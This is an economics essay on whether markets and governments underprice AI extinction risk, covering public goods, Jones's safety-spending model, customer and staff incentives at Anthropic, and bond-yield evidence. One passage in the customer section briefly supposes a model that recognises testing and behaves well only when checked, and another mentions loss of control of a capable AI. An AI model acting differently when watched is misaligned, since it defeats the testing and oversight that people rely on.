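If one country pays for research that makes AI less likely to kill everyone, every other country benefits too. A country with 4% of the world's people pays the whole cost but gets only about 4% of the lives saved, so each government has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. A public good is something people can benefit from without paying, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh argues that human survival is a global public good.

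Leigh adds that companies have stronger reasons to make AI powerful than to make it safe. A developer can sell a more capable model, but if the developer finds a better safety method, its rivals and later generations get much of the benefit. Future people can't reward the developer, since they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

All this supports the claim that a share price can be right for today's owners while leaving out what safety would be worth to foreigners and to people not yet born.

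The argument about future people is the weakest part of the case. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those who die but doesn't harm people who would never have existed. Markets also give future people some influence, because the price of a share today depends partly on what someone might pay for it in 2060. But owners have reason to care only about what later buyers would pay for the share, which is a tiny part of what staying alive would be worth to those buyers. The argument about free-riding between countries doesn't depend on future people.

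A higher risk of extinction may even make people less willing to pay to reduce it. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people value the future less when they might not live to see it. People who expect to die can still care about their children's future, but extinction would kill their descendants too, so they discount the future by the full annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and cutting the risk by half a percentage point raises that to 200. If the risk is 10%, the same cut raises humanity's expected future only from 10 years to about 10.5. People in greater danger therefore gain less from each small reduction in risk. This holds when the danger never ends, but if people only have to survive it once, a greater danger can be a reason to spend more.

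### A risk with no past record

Investors have to guess how likely an AI catastrophe is because there are no past ones to count. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" when nobody can work out the probabilities from data.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner collected expert guesses of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The guesses range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said about 50%. Altman, Amodei and Musk have given figures of about 10% to 25%.

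Growiec and Prettner point out that people often dismiss a danger as speculative because it has never happened. This is a bad reason to dismiss extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. If investors reason this way, they will underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

But a lack of data could lead investors to overestimate the risk. Some might demand a discount on AI shares because they don't know the odds, or might give too much weight to a frightening story. If LeCun is right, investors who ignore extinction have the probability right. Someone who thinks the market's estimate is too low therefore needs a reason other than the lack of data.

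The closest historical test is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. American shares fell by only about 7% and had mostly recovered by the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, found that the fall on the day after President Kennedy's televised address was smaller than some falls earlier that year. On the worst 1% of daily returns, however, they found that rising uncertainty had a significant effect in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They doubt that a stock market can properly price something as final as nuclear annihilation. Even in 1940, when France and Poland faced extinction as independent countries, their main share indexes fell by less than 25% from earlier peaks.

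The small fall in 1962 has several possible explanations. If investors thought a war would make shares worthless, a 7% fall would imply that they put the chance of war at about 7%. They may have been right, or they may have underestimated the danger and been lucky. They may also have ignored outcomes in which they wouldn't be alive to own anything. We can't tell from one crisis that ended peacefully which explanation is correct.

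### When optimists set the price

Investors disagree about AI, and a share price doesn't always reflect the average opinion. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $120 and pessimists think it is worth $60. If the optimists have enough money to buy every share, they will bid the price up to about $120, while the pessimists buy nothing. If the pessimists then grew more worried and cut their estimate to $10, the price wouldn't move. The economist Edward Miller set out this argument in 1977.

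Pessimists can push a share's price down by short selling, which means borrowing the share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. But they have to pay to borrow it, and their potential losses are unlimited because the price can keep rising. When short selling is difficult or expensive, the price stays closer to what optimists think the share is worth. This supports the claim that shares are overvalued. It also supports the claim that investors misjudge the probability of a catastrophe, if the optimists are the ones who underestimate it.

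Until November 2026 almost nobody could bet directly against Anthropic, because its shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. Now anyone who can borrow the shares can sell them short. They fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI shares, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). Cathie Wood's investment firm, ARK, bought $90.8 million of them. Short selling then increased, according to the headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. A lock-up temporarily stops early shareholders from selling after a listing, so more shares should be available to buy and borrow when it ends.

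This weakens the argument in Anthropic's case, but not in the case of OpenAI, which is still private. Pessimists could already bet against Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, and the shares of all three have risen enormously since 2022. Short sellers may also be betting on disappointing profits and have no view about catastrophe. Someone could be optimistic about a developer's profits and still think its models are very dangerous. Easier short selling would do little to correct a mistake in pricing the risk of extinction, because a short seller couldn't collect on that bet either.

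### How much should society spend?

Economists can estimate how much survival is worth without looking at share prices. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of a life when they set safety rules, a figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. The $50 trillion of harm in the earlier example would be equivalent to five million deaths at the same value.

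What people would pay to remove the whole risk is only part of the calculation, because spending might not remove much of it. In Jones's model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years, and can spend money beforehand to reduce it. The best amount to spend satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of national income to spend each year. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

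Jones then makes effectiveness depend on how much people have already spent. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

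| Assumption | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5% if spending is very effective, because less is needed to remove most of the removable risk. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount would be zero, since even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%.

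Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges that seemed plausible, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probability that society should spend the money. The least certain value is how much the spending would reduce the risk, because researchers can't test a programme's effect on the chance of an event that has never happened.

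Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, largely by limiting their own activity, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up. Spending 1% of American GDP on AI safety would cost more than $310 billion a year, less than half of what the four largest cloud companies expect to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

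These results count only the lives of people alive today, so they don't depend on any view about future generations. Growiec and Prettner also find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety. In some of their scenarios, where nobody can remove the risk completely, people would be better off not building the most powerful AI. In earlier work, though, Jones found that people might accept quite a large risk from AI if it reduced deaths from other causes.

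### Why underspending doesn't prove that shares are mispriced

Even if Jones is right that society spends far too little on AI safety, AI shares may not be overpriced. Jones considers what survival is worth to everyone, whereas a share's price depends on what its owner can expect to receive. If no law makes developers pay for the missing safety work, its cost doesn't reduce their profits, and investors are right to leave it out of the price.

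Even if governments neglect AI safety, markets may price the risk correctly, because investors could expect that neglect and already pay less for shares in companies that a disaster would hurt. Similarly, if a town refuses to repair its dam, the houses below it may sell at a price that correctly reflects the danger of a flood, because buyers can see that the town's decision is bad and pay less.

AI developers' shares would probably fall if the government later taxed the companies to pay for safety research. That fall would mean the old price was wrong only if investors should have seen the tax coming. The shares could even rise if the tax was small and the research made a disaster much less likely. Conversely, society could spend the right amount on safety while investors paid far too much for AI shares because they expected more customers than arrived.

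## Do customers, staff and shareholders reward a safer developer?

A developer has a commercial reason to make AI safer if somebody rewards it for doing so. Customers might pay more for a safer model, and researchers might accept lower pay to work at a careful company. Shareholders might vote for caution because a catastrophe could kill them too. If these rewards were large enough, developers would make AI safer without a law requiring it.

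### Customers who pay for a model's mistakes

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had given him wrong advice about bereavement fares. An airline that has to pay for such mistakes should be willing to pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer of them.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how far this goes. One developer sells its model to several companies that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. They act in this order:

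1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each agency can add safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

The agencies bear the cost of accidents. An agency's cost per sale is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The developer uses an amount n of safety data, and the agency adds an amount k. The overall safety level is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the extra cost of accidents at a safety level of 1 is b, and β is how quickly more training reduces that extra cost.

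Suppose b is $4 and β is 1. Raising the safety level from 1 to 4 then cuts the cost of accidents from $4 to $1 per sale. The agency saves $3, and the developer can charge it for part of that saving, so the developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents.

Competition between the agencies strengthens this incentive. A travel agency pays for its own accidents, so one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. In Gan's model of the AI race, the chance to take business from rivals makes developers less careful, because the fastest developer wins the prize while everyone shares the danger.

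Tsoy compares the safety levels that agencies choose with the level that would maximize the industry's profits and the level that would maximize profits plus consumers' benefits from the product. The first figures below are for three agencies with moderately similar services, and the second are for five with nearly identical services. Both sets are new calculations from Tsoy's formulas, with β set to 1.

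| Agencies | Similarity (0 to 1) | Safety level compared with the best for profits | Compared with the best for profits and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 29% higher | 9% lower |
| 5 | 0.9 | 107% higher | 14% higher |

Neither benchmark includes accident harm to consumers that the agencies don't pay for, so a safety level above both could still be too low for society. Extra competitors can also reduce safety in absolute terms, because each agency then sells less and saves less by preventing accidents.

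The developer, though, may spend too little on safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but the developer collects only part of the benefit through fees. If it can bargain for half of each agency's gain and ρ is 0.5, it uses about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for itself and the agencies together. The agencies may make up the difference with their own training, which costs more. They would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each agency negotiates its fee separately, and none wants to pay for its rivals' safety.

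A developer also has a stronger incentive to improve safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per use, because a price per use raises the cost of every sale and leaves less profit to share. With five nearly identical agencies, the developer's share of the gain falls from a half to about a third. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use.

Adding developers to the model lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety, provided customers can't switch easily. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, though a customer might well resent a chatbot that refuses harmless requests. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model.

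### What business customers seem to want

Anthropic tries to sell safety. Its information sheet for businesses presents its safety research as a way to keep AI reliable as it becomes more advanced. Dario Amodei told Fortune that he had found "synergies" between this research and models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety.

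Anthropic's sales fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, in which the most common measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These buyers could still require a minimum level of safety, so the survey doesn't show that they ignore it.

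Two events in 2026 are more informative. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its revenue kept growing quickly. If many customers had chosen Anthropic because of that promise, some should have left, although better products may have hidden the loss. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to about 45% for the quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to its models comparing less well with rivals' and notes that Claude Fable had problems over data retention. Businesses have their own reasons to care about how their data is handled, as they do about a chatbot's mistakes.

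A reputation for safety can also reduce sales. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing of "political backlash" and "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Failures that fall on other people

Customers' incentives weaken as more of the harm falls on people outside the sale, and as failures become too rare for a buyer to notice:

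| Failure | Who bears most of the cost? | Can a buyer compare developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to customers | The business using the model | Yes, with a short trial |
| Leaks of company data | The business and its customers | Partly, through audits and past incidents |
| Help with fraud or malware | The victims | Rarely |
| Help with a biological weapon | The public | No |
| Loss of control of a very capable AI | Possibly everyone | No |

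Customers can compare developers on common failures more easily than on the risk of catastrophe. If one chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations and another once in 500, a business with 100,000 conversations a day would see about 100 failures from the first and 200 from the second, and could choose between them after one day. But if one developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 2% chance, there is an 88% chance that neither will cause one in five years, so a buyer would probably see two identical records.

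A customer who wants to commit fraud or write malware may prefer a less safe model, and will try another developer if the first one refuses to help. Cybersecurity researchers say people have used Claude for fraud, malware and the theft of Mexican government data, according to a report on the AI Now Institute's website. These failures harmed people other than the user.

Work on everyday safety can still reduce the danger of a catastrophe. A developer can use similar training to stop a model from helping with fraud and with biological weapons. The security that protects customers' files may also make it harder for a hostile state to steal the model. Developers can afford more research on rare dangers if safe products sell well.

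But some dangers don't show up in everyday use. Developers reduce common mistakes by collecting examples, and there are none of an AI catastrophe. A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well whenever people are checking and still fail in a situation nobody had tried. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, a developer can make progress on one kind of safety without making much on the other.

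Reliability also makes AI more capable. If an AI agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the completion rate to about 90%. Businesses would pay for that improvement, but it would also let an agent carry out longer cyberattacks or more of the research needed to build its successor. Customers' demand for reliable models could therefore lead to dangerous capabilities sooner, even as it reduced everyday accidents.

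### Staff who leave

Researchers are hard to replace, and they may worry about dangers that customers don't pay to reduce. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was real but inadequate for the pressure it was under. He said people at both companies could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

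Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Because leaving cost him money, his resignation is better evidence of what he believes than a public statement would have been. He still had a financial interest in AI, though, because he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would.

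Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at the company and said he believed it was trying its best. So a researcher who thinks the danger is very high may still prefer to work on it from inside a developer.

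Hiring data seem to favour Anthropic, though its lead over Google DeepMind in retention is small. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire itself noted, however, that people would expect a fashionable start-up to attract staff from an older company.

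More recent figures come from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

This ratio depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. If each lost 10% of its staff a year, these growth rates alone would produce ratios of about 16, 11 and 4. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that companies that had already hired many AI staff went on to attract disproportionately more, which could also help a fast-growing developer whatever its attitude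 to safety.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares before a stock market listing. Some also missed the freedom to do long-term research. None of these reasons is about safety. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which has no comparable reputation for caution.

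Amodei has refused to match the largest salaries that Meta offers. If researchers join Anthropic for less money because they trust it more, they are in effect paying for safety. But many also received shares in a company whose value has risen enormously, so some may have earned more by turning down the higher salary.

Some researchers also move towards the work that worries Coxon. In July 2026 Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice-president responsible for safety research, left the start-up Thinking Machines. Within days The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

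Resignations may make a company less careful, because if the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried on average. People who leave may also start a competitor. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it took safety too lightly, and their company joined the race. In most of the formal models, an extra competitor increases the danger, though it might also persuade the others to be more careful.

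Employees would have more power if they threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. But those employees wanted their chief executive back, and nobody has yet organised a walkout of that size to slow development. Former staff told Nolan that Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

### Shareholders who want to survive

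An investor with $10,000 of AI shares would lose $1,000 if a pause cut share prices by 10%. For an investor who values their own life at Jones's figure of $10 million, the pause is worth that loss if it reduces their chance of dying by more than 0.01 percentage points. Most small shareholders who take the danger seriously should therefore want a pause. Some might still prefer speed, for example because they hope AI will cure a disease they have.

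A selfish investor should vote for a pause that is worth more to them in safety than it loses them financially, even if their vote is very unlikely to decide the matter. Suppose a pause would cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to each person, and the investor would expect to lose $1,000 financially. If their vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, voting for the pause is worth ten cents to them in safety, against an expected financial loss of a tenth of a cent. However, ten cents gives them little reason to spend an evening reading about the issue.

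An investor who buys shares receives the whole return on them, but the purchase has almost no effect on how dangerous AI becomes. The same person could therefore sensibly vote for a pause and still buy more shares. Small investors' fear of death may influence how they vote, but it will do little to raise a dangerous developer's cost of capital.

Large funds have more influence. If a fund invests for ten million savers and a vote would cut each one's risk of death by one percentage point, the vote is worth $1 trillion to them. But the fund's managers earn fees on the money they look after, and clients judge them on financial returns, which don't measure whether the savers are safer.

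### Investors who own several rivals

Some investors own shares in more than one developer. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index fund can own Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. These investors gain little when one of their companies beats another, and they lose on all of them in a catastrophe.

Gan doesn't model shared ownership, but the formula for racing developers can include it. Let w be the weight each developer gives to a dollar of its rivals' profits, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it values them as much as its own. Two things change. A developer now counts more of the hazard it creates, because it cares about its rivals' losses. It also gains less from winning the prize, because its rivals lose what it wins. The hurdle for a month's delay becomes:

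(Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π) / (1 + w(N − 1))

With three developers and Gan's baseline numbers, this gives:

| Weight on rivals' profits | Hurdle for a month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | between 53% and 75% |
| 0.25 | 4.25% | between 33% and 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | between 12% and 33% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

The ranges come from the nearest hurdles for which Gan reports a probability. The last row is the same as a common rule, since an investor with equal stakes in all three developers would want to maximize their combined profits. Even a weight of a quarter would make a large difference in this model.

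It is much less clear that real developers give their rivals' profits any weight. The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, which often have the same large shareholders. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that shared ownership had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, which would mean airlines were competing less hard. Other economists reanalysed the industry and found no such effect. If Azar, Schmalz and Tecu are right, shared owners of AI developers might slow the race but might also raise prices for customers.

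Shareholders also need votes to make a developer safer. Founders control Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without ordinary votes, though Anthropic says these generally convert into voting shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to developers, so a slower race could reduce their sales.

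### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most are advisory, so directors may ignore them even if they pass. Several have asked companies to report on their use of AI or on its risks:

- At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a report on misinformation created with AI.
- At Apple in February 2024, about 37% supported a report on how the company uses AI and what ethical rules it follows.
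- At Netflix in June 2024, about 43% supported a similar report.

In 2024, shareholder proposals about AI misinformation at Alphabet and Meta won less than 20% of the votes, but founders hold most of the votes at both companies. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it wins 16%, it has the support of 40% of the other shareholders' votes.

These results suggest that many investors want more information about AI. They don't show how many would accept lower profits to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because none of these proposals was to slow development. A report costs a company very little, but a long pause could cost its shareholders billions of dollars. At Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to defeat either kind of proposal.

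## What do bond and share prices reveal about AI risk?

Shareholders' votes on AI reports reveal little about how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Prices might reveal more, because investors lose money when they misjudge the future. Economists looking for signs of AI in prices have mostly studied government bonds. A bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends more directly on how much people want money later compared with now, whereas an AI company's share price depends on its profits as well as on what investors expect for the world.

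### Why hope and fear would both raise yields

In an online post in January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real yields would be high if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. If people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher return.

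The argument rests on a standard formula called the Ramsey rule. With the hazard of extinction as a separate term, it is:

r = ρ + γg + δ

- r is the real yield.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer to have money sooner.
- γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the yearly growth they expect in their consumption.
- δ (delta) is the yearly hazard of extinction.

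If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, the rule gives these yields:

| What people expect | Calculation | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1%, no extinction hazard | 1% + 2 × 1% | 3% |
| Growth of 1%, extinction hazard of 1% a year | 1% + 2 × 1% + 1% | 4% |
| Growth of 5%, no extinction hazard | 1% + 2 × 5% | 11% |

Some forecasters think advanced AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. In Chow and colleagues' example, where γ is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real yields from 3% to 31%. Real yields in their data never went above 5%.

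### The evidence for the rule

Later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tested the growth part of the argument. It compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the oldest data start in 1985, so they contain very few separate 20-year periods, and growth in the four countries tends to move together.

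They therefore also used professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries to calculate real yields on ordinary bonds. Long-term real yields again tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. Earlier researchers often found a weak or even negative link, but many studied short-term interest rates, which central banks set partly in response to the state of the economy.

Evidence about extinction is much scarcer, because nobody has a record of how its probability has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but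 they don't show that investors respond the same way to a danger that many of them have barely considered.

### What low yields could rule out

The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations for such low yields. Investors might be right that AI was unlikely to transform the world in the next 30 to 50 years, or they might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet that yields would rise. Chow and colleagues thought such a mistake would allow at least $1 trillion to be made in the US government bond market alone. A bet on rising yields could pay off only if other investors became worried while markets were still open.

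They considered the first explanation reasonable, and thought markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that AI would transform the world within ten years. But their formula also implies that a moderate fear of extinction would be hard to see in a 30-year yield. The bond's price would fall in proportion to the chance of extinction, and this loss would be spread over 30 years of interest:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
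|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.6 |

During 2022 alone, the yield moved by more than 1.6 percentage points for reasons that had little to do with AI, so an extra 0.4 points would have been easy to miss. Low yields were therefore good evidence that investors as a whole didn't expect to die from AI, but weak evidence about whether they put the chance at zero or 10%.

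Uncertainty has a similar effect when people expect a boom. Suppose γ is 1 and growth is 2% for 20 years, then 30% for ten. If people were certain of this, the 30-year yield would be about 12.3%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the yield would rise only from 3% to about 3.3%. A saver gets most of the benefit of a bond in futures without a boom, so those futures largely determine its price.

Shorter-term bonds are better for detecting fear of an imminent catastrophe. If investors believed that AI had a 75% chance of killing everyone within the next ten years, the rule implies that the ten-year real yield would be almost 14 percentage points higher, but it has not risen by anything close to that.

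### Reasons the rule might fail

People may not change their saving as the rule implies. Some will plan as if they will survive, since their savings will matter only if they do. Even someone who followed the rule exactly would save only slightly less if the chance of extinction were small.

Faster growth may also leave people wanting more money. The economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, people soon value an extra dollar less. If AI leads to new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, even rich people might save to buy them. Andrews and Farboodi note that in some models where the variety of goods grows, faster growth can leave real yields flat or lower them.

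The benefits of growth might also go to a small group while everyone else keeps saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people have more influence on interest rates because they have more money to save or spend. They add that the whole economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that support both sides. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that households competing to own capital could push interest rates up well before AI transforms the economy. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the gains from AI are unequal, and the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca calibrated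 this model with plausible values, so the results show only that yields could fall.

The rule also covers only extinction. A disaster that left survivors poorer would make safe bonds more valuable, which would lower their yields. With a γ of 2, a 10% chance of a disaster that halved consumption would cut the annual yield on a ten-year bond by about 2.6 percentage points, while a 10% chance of extinction would raise it by only about 1.1. An investor who feared both might therefore accept a lower yield than one who feared neither, so low yields can't rule out widespread fear of a survivable catastrophe.

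### Why yields have risen since

On 31 March 2026 the 30-year real yield was 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded that day, Halperin called this yield the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He said markets were not pricing in an AI-driven boom with much confidence over the next five, ten or perhaps 20 years. He also accepted that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

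By August the 30-year real yield was near 3%, close to an 18-year high. The Federal Reserve's monthly series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (FRED, 2026), begins in February 2010, so comparisons with earlier years depend on other data. The latest figure is for ten-year bonds, which had a real yield of 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Their real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

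If the whole 1.35-point increase came from fear of extinction, the Ramsey rule would imply an extra extinction risk of 1.35% a year, or about 13% over ten years. If it all came from hopes of faster growth and γ was 2, people would have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.7 points a year. But a government or company that needs to borrow more may have to offer a higher yield even if nobody has changed their mind about the future.

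Most analysts attributed the rise in yields to heavy borrowing. Robertson linked the rise in August to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Inflation doesn't seem to be the main cause, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February had been in real yields. Halperin had already said in March that borrowing to build data centres was probably pushing interest rates up.

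Analysts disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. On 15 October the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports were worse than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to doubts about whether the AI investment boom could last. That week the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. Yardeni thinks yields had risen earlier mainly because the economy was growing faster than expected.

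*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by looking at a fall in AI shares in early November. If the AI boom had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have dropped when investors began to doubt the boom. But the yield for the ten-year period starting ten years ahead barely moved. Brooks blames government deficits for the upward pressure on yields, and points out that corporate borrowing is much lower relative to its past level than government borrowing is.

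Both arguments rest on a few days of trading, when investors were also reacting to inflation, jobs data and an election, so we can't tell from them how much AI has contributed. But all of these explanations involve borrowing or ordinary growth, so the rise since 2022 is weak evidence that investors have become more afraid of extinction.

### Thirty model releases

Researchers can reduce the influence of other news by studying how yields move around many AI announcements. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors believed faster AI progress would bring explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen when a model was better than expected.

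Instead, yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds and remained lower for about six weeks after the release. At some maturities, the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points, measured from 30 trading days before the release.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive to judge which releases were good news about AI progress. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 "good news" releases, and the changes around the others were smaller and statistically insignificant.

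They tested in several ways whether this could be chance. First, they drew 5,000 sets of false release dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set, and checked how often the false dates produced equally large changes. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This accounted for developers possibly timing their releases in response to each other, but it required leaving out releases after early July 2025.

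The table gives the p-value for each test, which is roughly the probability of seeing yield changes at least this large if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The figures are adjusted because Andrews and Farboodi tested many bonds.

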